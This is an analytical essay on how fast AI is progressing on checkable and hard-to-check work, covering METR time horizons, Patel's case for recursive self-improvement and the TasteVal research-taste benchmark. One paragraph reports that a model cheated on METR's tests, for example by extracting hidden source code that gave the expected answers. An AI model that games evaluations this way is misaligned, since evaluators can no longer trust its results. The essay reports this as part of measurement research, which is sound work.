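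Greenblatt counts only a limited part of current AI research as easily checked software. Writing a fast version of a precisely specified experiment qualifies, because a program can check it against a slow version known to be correct. Optimising a full-scale training run doesn't, because each check is an expensive experiment. New training environments are a doubtful case, because nobody can quickly tell whether an environment is sound or how much harm a flawed one does.

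### Passing tests and writing code that people will accept

Evidence that tests overstate the quality of AI's code goes back to METR's first work on time horizons in 2025. METR rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a tidy exercise. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that no model at the time succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been the headline result.

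In August 2025 METR also compared the two standards directly by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests on 38 percent of the tasks, but none of it was ready to merge. The usual faults were missing tests, missing documentation and poor style. In a later METR study of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real repairs to open-source software, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, according to a review on the programming blog emptysqua.re.

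The two studies used different models and tasks, so the move from none to about half isn't a trend. But they do show that a pass rate doesn't measure how often the work is finished. The same blog post proposes a practical rule that if a task would take a person a month and there is a reliable test for the result, some model will succeed half the time within five years, perhaps with only better prompting and tools. Greenblatt's experiments suggest that for some kinds of software this took months rather than years.

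### METR's update of November 2026

To calculate a time horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t, h is the horizon, meaning the task length at which the model succeeds 50 percent of the time, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model can't be trusted with every task shorter than its horizon. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) says that some tasks, including poorly verifiable ones, are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. If β is 1 and the horizon is 40 hours, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on 10-hour tasks and 98 percent of the time on tasks of about 49 minutes.

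By early 2026 the best models were nearly too capable for METR's test to measure. According to Understanding AI, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it solves, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. METR estimated that model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In June METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit for the model's horizon. On a more open-ended research task, the same model chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information.

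The 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers both sides of this contrast. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that depend on judgement. The exponential trend continued on the long tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

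In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, the models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Still, METR rated the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But METR has only a few such tasks, and a change in verbal grade isn't enough to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

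Even for software, the measurements are becoming less certain. People have attempted many of the shorter tasks, but METR mostly had to estimate how long the new ones would take people. Models also cheat. In June, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how evaluators treated its attempts to exploit the test. The model had, for instance, extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested in the same setup.

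Two reanalyses help show which parts of METR's time horizon results are reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human working times through the full calculation. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour ones. The trend is a good record of steady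 improvement on this kind of task, but "a week" is a rough label for the horizon AI has reached.

### Scoring Cotra's forecasts

On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. Within two months of the forecast, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) raised the estimate to more than 100 hours.

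A working week is about 40 hours, so the November result falls near the top of the January range. Cotra was right in March that the first forecast was too low, but the revised one looks too high so far. At one doubling every 3.6 months, going from 40 hours to 100 would take almost five months. The new tasks differ from those Cotra was forecasting, and most of their human times are estimates, so this assessment is provisional too.

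In the same post, Cotra predicted that agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others, because a project that would take a person a year is often a bundle of tasks of a few weeks each. Cotra expected this to work surprisingly well for many software projects but not completely, because people on a project rely on a shared sense of the whole that isn't written down in tickets. Splitting a six-month project into tasks that don't require this shared sense might itself take two months.

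Both parts of the forecast have some support. In June METR reported on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. Current agents could complete tasks that would take people weeks. Greenblatt's agents did months of work but kept losing track of the larger goal. The forecast's number of hours can turn out to be wrong, but "surprisingly well" has no threshold, so two readers could score the forecast differently on the same facts.

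### What happens on the job

Companies have begun to publish results on how well AI does their employees' work. On 18 November OpenAI released *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of coding agents in its research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed without human help 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference systems, which run finished models.

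The worst result is in programming, so the results don't follow the usual division between checkable code and uncheckable judgement. Greenblatt's distinction may explain this, because code that serves a model to millions of users can pass every small test and still fail at full scale, and a full-scale test is expensive. The programming task may also simply be harder.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do in practice. It compares the companies' figures with horizons inferred from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80 percent success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The table lists these figures with the others.

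| Kind of work | Success rate | Length in human time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, easily checked software (Greenblatt) | 50% | a month to several years | March 2026 |
| METR's earlier software tasks, Opus 4.6 | 50% | about 12 hours | February 2026 |
| METR's updated tasks | about 50% | about a working week | November 2026 |
| OpenAI research tasks | 46% | 2 to 4 hours | November 2026 |
| OpenAI internal tasks (Naam, adjusted) | 80% | 16 minutes | 2026 |
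| Google internal tasks (Naam) | 80% | 9 minutes | 2026 |

The top and bottom rows differ partly because their success rates differ. At a success rate of roughly 50 percent, METR's tasks are still 10 to 20 times as long as OpenAI's. In March, Greenblatt estimated this gap at a factor of two or three and saw no sign that it was growing fast. The November figures suggest that it has grown or that Greenblatt underestimated it.

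However, the gap also reflects factors other than verifiability. METR notes that its human testers were skilled professionals but that engineers at AI companies would be faster, so the same task would count as shorter inside a company. Employees also know their own systems, while an agent starts each task without that knowledge. And an employee may keep the easy work and give the agent the awkward parts, which would lower its success rate, or do the reverse, which would raise it.

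Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on its own work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of capabilities.

### Transfer or separate training

AI has clearly improved at programming and at some judgement tasks while improving at mathematics. That alone is little evidence of transfer, because companies also train their models directly on programming. Hilton's impression in 2025 was that easily verified tasks had driven the progress in coding, with some transfer to tasks that are harder to verify.

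The improvement in designing evaluations is more interesting, because no program can mark the result. It could come from transfer, from larger models trained on more text, or from companies that have started to train on research work with expert graders. Greenblatt favours a combination of the last two, in which judgement comes mostly from the first stage of training on text, or from reinforcement learning in the field concerned, and doesn't generalise well from one field to another. Greenblatt guesses that the first stage improves two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole, which would explain why judgement improves but lags. Nobody outside the companies can test this, since they don't publish what each model was trained on.

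The essay *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* raises a different doubt, about whether such tasks are really uncheckable. A task can look uncheckable only because early attempts are too poor to grade. METR's evaluation task may be an example. When no design is usable, reviewers can do little more than reject them all, so a model that has improved from hopeless to mediocre gets the same verdict as before. Once a design is good enough to run, METR can try it on several models and see whether it separates strong ones from weak ones, a partial check that wasn't possible a year earlier.

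If that is common, progress on hard-to-verify work may look slow for a long time and then suddenly become measurable. But the objection has a limit, because better writing doesn't settle readers' disagreements about fiction, and it can take as long to show that a research programme is brilliant as it takes for a poor one to fail.

METR's tests show how much easier it is to be confident about checkable work. In September, METR tried Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments that people had already rated. METR later found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1, but only "on verifiable tasks". Much of the evidence came from the training contest. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

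### Physics and the cost of an experiment

Most of the waiting in physics is for experiments, which even a perfect theorem prover wouldn't shorten. The October proofs about quantum Yang–Mills theory concern only its mathematics. Physicists test whether the theory describes nature by colliding particles and measuring the results. Hilton expected superhuman mathematics to transform theoretical physics but to give the experimental sciences only a noticeable speedup, because a lack of formal results seldom holds them back.

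Several commenters thought this too cautious. One suggested that better mathematics might make the equations for plasma in a fusion reactor tractable. Another proposed that some industries build and test prototypes only because mathematicians are slow and expensive. If a proof took hours, the commenter said, an engineer might go through dozens of designs a day for $1,000, instead of spending six months and $50,000 on each one. The commenter could not name such an industry. Someone replied by rewriting the sentence with protein structure prediction in place of mathematics.

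Protein structure is a useful comparison because predictions could be checked against experiments. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and determining that shape in a laboratory could take months or years. Every two years, the organisers of the CASP competition collect shapes that laboratories have determined but not published, and ask entrants to predict them from the amino acid sequence alone. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100. A score of about 90 is comparable with experimental results.

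DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 known protein structures, and its success owed nothing to transfer from mathematical proofs. Laboratories had spent decades determining those structures and depositing them in a public archive, so the expensive checking was done before training began. Predicting a protein's shape well doesn't establish which protein is worth making, and laboratories still have to test newly designed ones. Physicists have no comparable archive for training an AI to choose between theories of dark matter, because nobody yet knows which theory is right.

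## Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research is checkable enough

AI researchers usually get experimental results faster than physicists do, because their experiments run on computers. A lab can often find out overnight whether a change to a training method helped. In an essay of 13 November 2026, Patel bases a forecast on this advantage. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. After three months of debating the question and watching AI's progress in mathematics, he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 was plausible.

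The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems are exceptionally good at well-scoped problems, meaning those with a clear goal and a checkable answer.
2. AI research consists largely of such problems.
3. AI research produces general methods, which improve models at many kinds of work at once.
4. Therefore, AI systems with a narrow skill at AI research will soon build successors with broad ability.

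The mathematical results support the first premise. Patel agrees with Ord that AI has shown little sign of asking powerful questions, but he draws the opposite conclusion because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem anyway.

Patel thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months, and reach broad expertise soon afterwards. Forecasters usually separate these two milestones. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses terms for them from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A "superhuman AI researcher" can take over AI research and perhaps little else, while a "top-expert-dominating AI" could automate all white-collar work.

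In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) imagines AI making as much progress in one year as it made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That progress took OpenAI about six years, so research would have to go roughly six times as fast. By Amdahl's law, this is possible only if no more than a sixth of the work continues at its old pace, and that sixth has to include both waiting for large training runs and human judgement.

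Patel cites METR's study of Anthropic and figures from two companies as signs that the process has begun. The heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over one summer. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent six months earlier. The OpenAI figure measures spending on agents, not results, and the Anthropic figure depends on what the company counts as leading.

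### Why scoped problems matter more than in mathematics

Mathematicians want to understand things, and most conjectures matter to them mainly because trying to prove them may lead to a new theory. Patel thinks the invention of group theory or the Cartesian grid did far more for mathematics than an exact answer to Erdős's question about unit distances could. An AI company, by contrast, wants training recipes that work and is usually content not to know why they do. Deep learning has advanced a great deal over fifteen years without much new theory.

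Small results also add up more readily in AI research than in mathematics, where many minor lemmas seldom amount to a theory. Suppose an AI system finds 50 minor changes to a training recipe, each of which cuts the computing needed by 2 percent. If the savings combine, the recipe needs 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, of the original computing, which makes it 2.7 times as efficient.

Patel also thinks AI research benefits from the two strengths that models showed in the mathematical results, persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields. *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity*, an essay from June 2026, makes a similar case. People find it harder to combine ideas from more distant fields, while a model that has read everything has hardly any extra difficulty. But most distant combinations are worthless, so this strength is useful only where somebody can easily pick out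 the good ones. The essay calls AI research "instantly benchmarked, self-grading".

### Inventing the transformer two years early

Patel's main example is the transformer, the neural network design used in almost all current language models. Researchers at Google introduced it in June 2017, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas has told Patel that people could have invented it two years sooner.

Most language systems of the time were recurrent. They read a text one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. A text of 1,000 words took 1,000 steps that couldn't run in parallel, and anything important in the first word had to survive all the later updates. Attention lets each word draw directly on every other word. For word i, an attention layer computes

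zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where vⱼ is the information that word j offers and aᵢⱼ is a weight that depends on how well words i and j match. The weights for each word add up to 1. A graphics processor can compute the sums for all the words at the same time.

Translation systems had used attention alongside recurrence since 2014, and many researchers already saw that attention could help with both parallel training and long texts. The 2017 paper proposed dropping recurrence. *LLM History Series* describes the resulting design as a stack of attention layers and simple feed-forward layers, with residual connections (which let information skip a layer) and layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers in a stable range). In tests on English–German translation, the design beat the best previous score by about two points after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors. The problem was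 well scoped, and solving it required familiar parts and a test that took little compute.

But two years is a generous estimate. Researchers published residual connections in December 2015 and layer normalisation in July 2016, so anyone working in mid-2015 would have had to invent both or do without them. The right components are also much easier to identify in hindsight. A researcher choosing whether to include each of 20 promising components would have faced about a million combinations. Even the smaller version of the transformer took half a day to train on eight processors, so testing every combination would have been impractical, and the researcher would have needed research taste to narrow the list. *You Could Have Invented Transformers* derives the design in a few natural steps, but calls that history imaginary and says the real discovery took "a huge amount of trial-and-error". That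 supports Patel's emphasis on persistence more than the idea that the answer was obvious.

The translation score also showed only that the inventors had a better translator. It took a few more years and far more money to see the design's greatest advantage, which is that it keeps improving as companies make it larger.

In AI research, small tests often fail to show how much a technique would help at a larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A researcher who tested it only at the small scale might well discard it, and the larger test takes 100,000 times as much computation. Davidson thinks that such techniques only slightly weaken the case for an intelligence explosion, given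 how companies probably measure their progress. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few of them may account for much of the field's efficiency gains, in which case some of the most valuable ideas in AI research are among the most expensive to check.

### Three measures of general progress

If AI systems are to improve AI in general, they need a measure of general improvement. Patel's first candidate is the loss on held-out text, meaning text that the model did not see in training. For a text of N tokens x₁, …, x_N, the loss is

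L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gives every correct token a probability of one half, L is log 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity, another common measure, is e^L, which is 2 in this case.

Loss reflects much of what a model knows, because almost any knowledge helps it predict some text. Being able to do a calculation, for example, helps it predict the next line of a worked one. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a good guide to progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But loss is an average dominated by ordinary words. If one token in a thousand depends on difficult reasoning, and a new model doubles the probability it gives to those tokens, the loss falls by only 0.0007.

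Pre-training loss also doesn't measure the effects of later training. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

A fall in loss also doesn't show what caused it. OpenAI recently published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. AI speeding up AI research could explain the change, but a pseudonymous commenter, gw, suggests another explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then solved the problem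 and released two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power to apply it to. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but thinks any other explanation has to be shown to be better.

Patel's second measure is how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. People usually need only a few hours, and current models are much slower. Unlike loss, this measures learning itself. It would stop doing so if a company trained its models on thousands of games, because a new game would then contain little that was new to them. Games also give players quick feedback, unlike most jobs. In the November debate Patel hosted, Erdil predicted that within a year AI would be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online games shop, but his median date for full automation of work was 2040. He evidently doesn't think that beating games implies being able to do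 most jobs.

The third test is whether an AI trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. It is the only one of the three that requires a new concept, so it comes closest to the ability that Ord finds missing. But those texts contain nothing about curved spaces, electromagnetism or the odd drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers identified in 1859, so a failure might mean only that the AI lacked the evidence. A later cut-off date would supply the evidence along with some of the reasoning, since Einstein had published one of the theory's central ideas by 1907. The people running the test also know the answer, and they could give much of it away by suggesting that the AI think about curvature. And if a developer kept adjusting a system until it found relativity, its success might not show that it could form other new concepts.

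### Cindy Wu's objection

Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the hard part, which is defining the metric to improve on. She argued that a metric that a model can't game depends on good data and training environments. She called turning vague goals into something a computer can score "most of the game of making AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and said mistakes are hard to fix later.

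In the replies of 24 November, Patel answers that the metrics exist, and calls loss "extremely verifiable". He also makes the better argument that real advances show up on many metrics at once. A trick that exploits the flaws of one metric will seldom improve ten others. Researchers designed the transformer to beat the best translation systems, and it also proved good at predicting text and generating images. Researchers developed the methods behind reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and those models are now useful for much else.

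Using several metrics protects well against a flaw in any one of them, but less well if they all have the same gap. They probably will, because a lab can only optimise what it can score quickly. For example, loss, games and mathematics problems together don't measure whether a five-year plan was sound.

A study from Patel's own team illustrates Wu's point. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares models trained on different collections of text, so their loss on one fixed collection wouldn't be a fair measure. The team instead used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At the largest scale, a model recipe called NeoX did worse on these benchmarks than the older GPT-2 recipe but had a better loss on a collection of educational web pages. The discrepancy may be noise, but a researcher, human or AI, would still have had to decide which result to believe.

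### Whether the data can be automated

Wu also complained that Patel assumes AI will produce the necessary data. When Max Farrens, the podcast's general manager, pressed Patel on the same point, Patel cited the results of that study, which Princeton student Jerry Han worked on.

The team took one public model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. They then estimated how much computing each combination needed to reach a given score. Over the six years, better data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying the two gains would give about 44, but the team estimated the combined gain at a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. The improvements evidently overlap, though the estimates are uncertain.

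This initially seems to support Wu, because it suggests that data matters more than algorithms. Beren Millidge had already argued, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all the progress that computing power doesn't explain. The person who shared that essay concluded that progress will slow when the data runs out, which they expect between 2028 and 2031.

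Patel, however, argues that selecting training data takes skill in machine learning but no expertise in law or medicine. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For the 2025 collection, researchers trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model, and kept those. Greenblatt adds that automated researchers could do such work by training small models on different sets of pages and keeping the set that produces the best model, which would make selecting data another checkable problem.

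That is persuasive for filtering, but Patel also credits the improvement to better synthetic data (text that models write for training), which the study did not investigate. Most of the collections were also selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much a better selection can add. The largest runs used 10^19 operations, about two million times fewer than outside estimates for GPT-4. The team suspects that careful selection matters less for large models, which can also learn from mediocre text.

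The study also covers only pre-training and acknowledges that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, the labs rely on the expert-built training environments that invertedpassion describes. Building those environments is the work Wu had in mind, and Patel's point about machine learning researchers who know no other field doesn't apply to that work.

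### Benchmarks and jobs

A commenter named Jim asked whether Patel had a real job that involved using AI every day, because Jim did and saw nothing like the progress the essay describes. Patel largely agrees with Jim about the present. He thinks AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that even GPT-6 is a narrow system that can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't replace his video editor. But GPT-6 does nearly everything better than GPT-3 did. Patel's argument requires only that AI become good at AI research, since its successors could then take on the other jobs.

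Patel has made the same complaint as Jim. In an earlier essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described spending more than a hundred hours on small AI tools for tasks such as tidying transcripts and finding clips to post. The experience made Patel expect slower progress.

Patel states these doubts most fully in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He recalls a dinner at which a biologist described looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point, because another laboratory prepares its slides differently, the next task is different again, and employers value people for learning each task without a training programme built for it.

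Patel therefore found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build a system that has it. Patel also pointed out that labs were paying experts to teach models Excel and web browsing in advance, which they would have little reason to do if they expected models to learn on the job soon. At the time, Patel expected human-level learning on the job to be five to ten years away.

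A commenter on the December essay anticipated the argument Patel later adopted. The commenter wrote that even if such learning was 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, AI that could write all the code and interpret most experiments might shorten that to one to three years. The commenter also thought a large group of AI agents could make up for slow learning by collecting data from thousands of copies at once, but not for skills like fighting a war, since the copies can't each be sent to a different war.

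Mathematics changed Patel's mind. The 2026 results show that an AI can solve extremely hard problems without learning the way a child does. This undermines the intuition behind "super implausible", but it doesn't show that inventing a better learner is the same kind of problem. The labs also still buy thousands of training environments, which by Patel's 2025 test means they don't expect models to teach themselves soon. However, they may be buying them only to improve their products in the meantime.

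### The case that gains will stay where checking is easy

Two months before the November essay, three researchers told Patel why superintelligence might not arrive. He asked them to suppose that the world in 2036 had not been transformed, and to name the most likely technical reason (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*).

Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, imagined AI that becomes extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment but never generalises much further. Millidge thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent in practice. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, said a cycle might continue in which each new model amazes people, then starts to feel stupid after a month of use. Each model catches up with people in some areas, but its weak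 judgement and poor ability to check its own work still hold research back. Schulman thought this was why a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher a hundred times as productive.

Charlie O'Neill, of Baseten, wondered how far the current approach, a transformer plus reinforcement learning, is from the best learner that could run on a chip. O'Neill could imagine a company running hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI slightly better than every human researcher, and those copies continuing with the current approach without ever finding a much better one. They would do scoped work well, but they would be working on the wrong things. Many people assume instead that so many copies would overcome any bottleneck.

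Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, makes the related prediction that models will become superhuman at engineering large training runs within a few years. Lambert also expects that experiments will be much easier and good ideas will be worth more than good execution, but that the resulting models will not be "dramatically different in nature".

*Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity* accepts that AI research is checkable but rejects Patel's conclusion for much of the economy. In business strategy, for example, ideas may take no effort to produce, but finding out which ones work takes as long as ever. The one exception in the essay is that checking would speed up there too if simulations of markets and societies became realistic enough.

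The day after the October release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a broader doubt in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026). He thought the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or only a clever use of Lean and synthetic data "with no generality whatsoever". OpenAI had published too little about its methods for anyone to tell. But Patel's argument can still hold even if the system has no generality, because a company can train its models for AI research directly.

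### The premise that carries the most weight

The argument depends most on its third premise, that AI research produces general methods. If AI research is less checkable than Patel believes, people will have to direct more of it, and the progress he forecasts will come later. But if the research doesn't produce general methods, speeding it up will bring faster gains on whatever the labs can measure and may not lead to broad ability at all.

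History supports this premise more for methods than for the abilities they produce. The transformer works on text, images and protein structures, and reinforcement learning works wherever there is a reliable grader. But a model trained with a general method can still have narrow abilities, because its abilities depend on what it was trained to do. When Yin and colleagues trained small models on mathematics, the models improved at conversation, but less than they did with direct training. The labs are also still adding skills one training environment at a time.

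To get from narrow skill to broad ability, automated researchers would probably have to find a method that lets a model learn an unfamiliar job about as quickly as a person does. None of the advances Patel cites has done that. Whether finding such a method is a well-scoped problem depends on having a good measure of this kind of learning. Of Patel's three measures, mastering a new video game comes closest. A model that learned new games much faster, without having practised on thousands of others, would be strong evidence for Patel's view.

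## Two tests of AI research ability: TasteVal and InnovationEval

Patel's claim that AI research is checkable holds better for carrying out experiments than for choosing them. A program can check that training code runs and follows its instructions, but nobody can tell whether an experiment was worth running until it has run on expensive processors. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers, who thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

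Researchers who choose experiments well need less computing time to find improvements. Suppose one in 20 plausible changes to a training recipe works, and each test takes two hours on a graphics processor (GPU). Someone who picks changes at random needs 20 tests on average, or 40 hours, to find one that works. Someone whose picks work one time in five needs 10 hours on average, so choosing better has the same effect as having four times the GPU time. This is why some takeoff models include research taste as a parameter.

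*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides research taste into two parts. Strategic taste means choosing a good problem and noticing when an odd result deserves attention. Tactical taste means designing experiments that settle a question and interpreting the results.

### How TasteVal separates judgement from coding

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures tactical taste on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training text, fine-tuning models and protecting them against hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar task that is not part of the test. In it, the researcher chooses 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss on good text, with each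 language counting equally. The pages contain 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu. An equal split would give each language about 55.5 million tokens, so the model would train on the same Zulu pages between four and five times. The researcher has to judge whether that much repetition is worthwhile and which pages to discard.

The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in every case, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. One monitoring model rejects descriptions so vague that the coding agent would have to make research decisions. Another rejects the coding agent's reports if they contain advice. Each attempt can use one Nvidia H100 GPU for up to 40 hours and must finish within 120 hours overall. The model can see each solution's score on a validation set, but its final result comes from a hidden test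 set.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same coding agent and budgets. They were paid to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but they could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and each model attempted it six times. The comparison favours the humans because it sets a model's average attempt against the best human one.

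Directing another agent might have hurt the models' performance, so Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both its own job and the other agent's. It did about as well as before.

### What it means to be 2.3 times as efficient

The main measure, the *compute multiplier*, compares how long two runs take to reach the same score, namely the final score of the weaker run:

multiplier = GPU-hours the best expert needed / GPU-hours the model needed.

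If the best expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and a model reaches that score after 17.4 hours, the model's multiplier is 40/17.4, or about 2.3. If another model finishes its 40 hours with a score that the expert reached after 10, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

The overall figure is a geometric mean across tasks, so a model with a multiplier of 23 on one task and 0.23 on another would average 2.3. Real multipliers often differ between tasks by a factor of 100 or more, which makes the overall figure for any single model uncertain. Comparisons with the experts also become uninformative when a model is far better or worse than they are, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and the oldest with GPT-4, then converted the results to the human scale.

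The table shows some of the results. The final score does not account for computing time. A deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert's solution scores 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 | 0.92 |
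| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

Of these models, only Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead of the best experts. It cost $282 per attempt, while an expert cost $9,123, including salary.

The multiplier, which measures how quickly models reach a given result, doubled about every 14 months for the best models until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3.0 months since then, with a 95 percent interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. The final score has doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. These rates probably differ because progress slows down within a run. Even Fable 5.1 improved its chosen solution after the 30th hour in only 43 percent of its attempts. Once the expert's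 progress has almost stopped, the expert would need many more hours to reach a slightly better score. Opus 5.5 could therefore match the best expert in less than half the time and still finish only 14 percent ahead.

### Judgement with and without a clear score

In TasteVal the researcher always has a reliable measure of progress, which usually takes less than ten minutes to compute. To find out how much the measure helps, Jaffe and Sherburn removed it from four of the tasks. They told the models that a hidden score existed but gave them no validation data and no description of how the score worked.

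Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, chance could explain either drop. The experts had attempted only the normal version, so nobody knows how much their performance would have dropped. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, but scores on that part often predicted the hidden score poorly. Opus 5.0 often assembled public datasets to match its guess about the hidden data. Cindy Wu accused Patel of skipping the step of choosing a measure, and the newer model was better at that step here, though on a small scale.

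TasteVal therefore measures only tactical taste, on tasks with a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that it does not test the choice of problems, and that frontier research involves much larger experiments and less reliable feedback.

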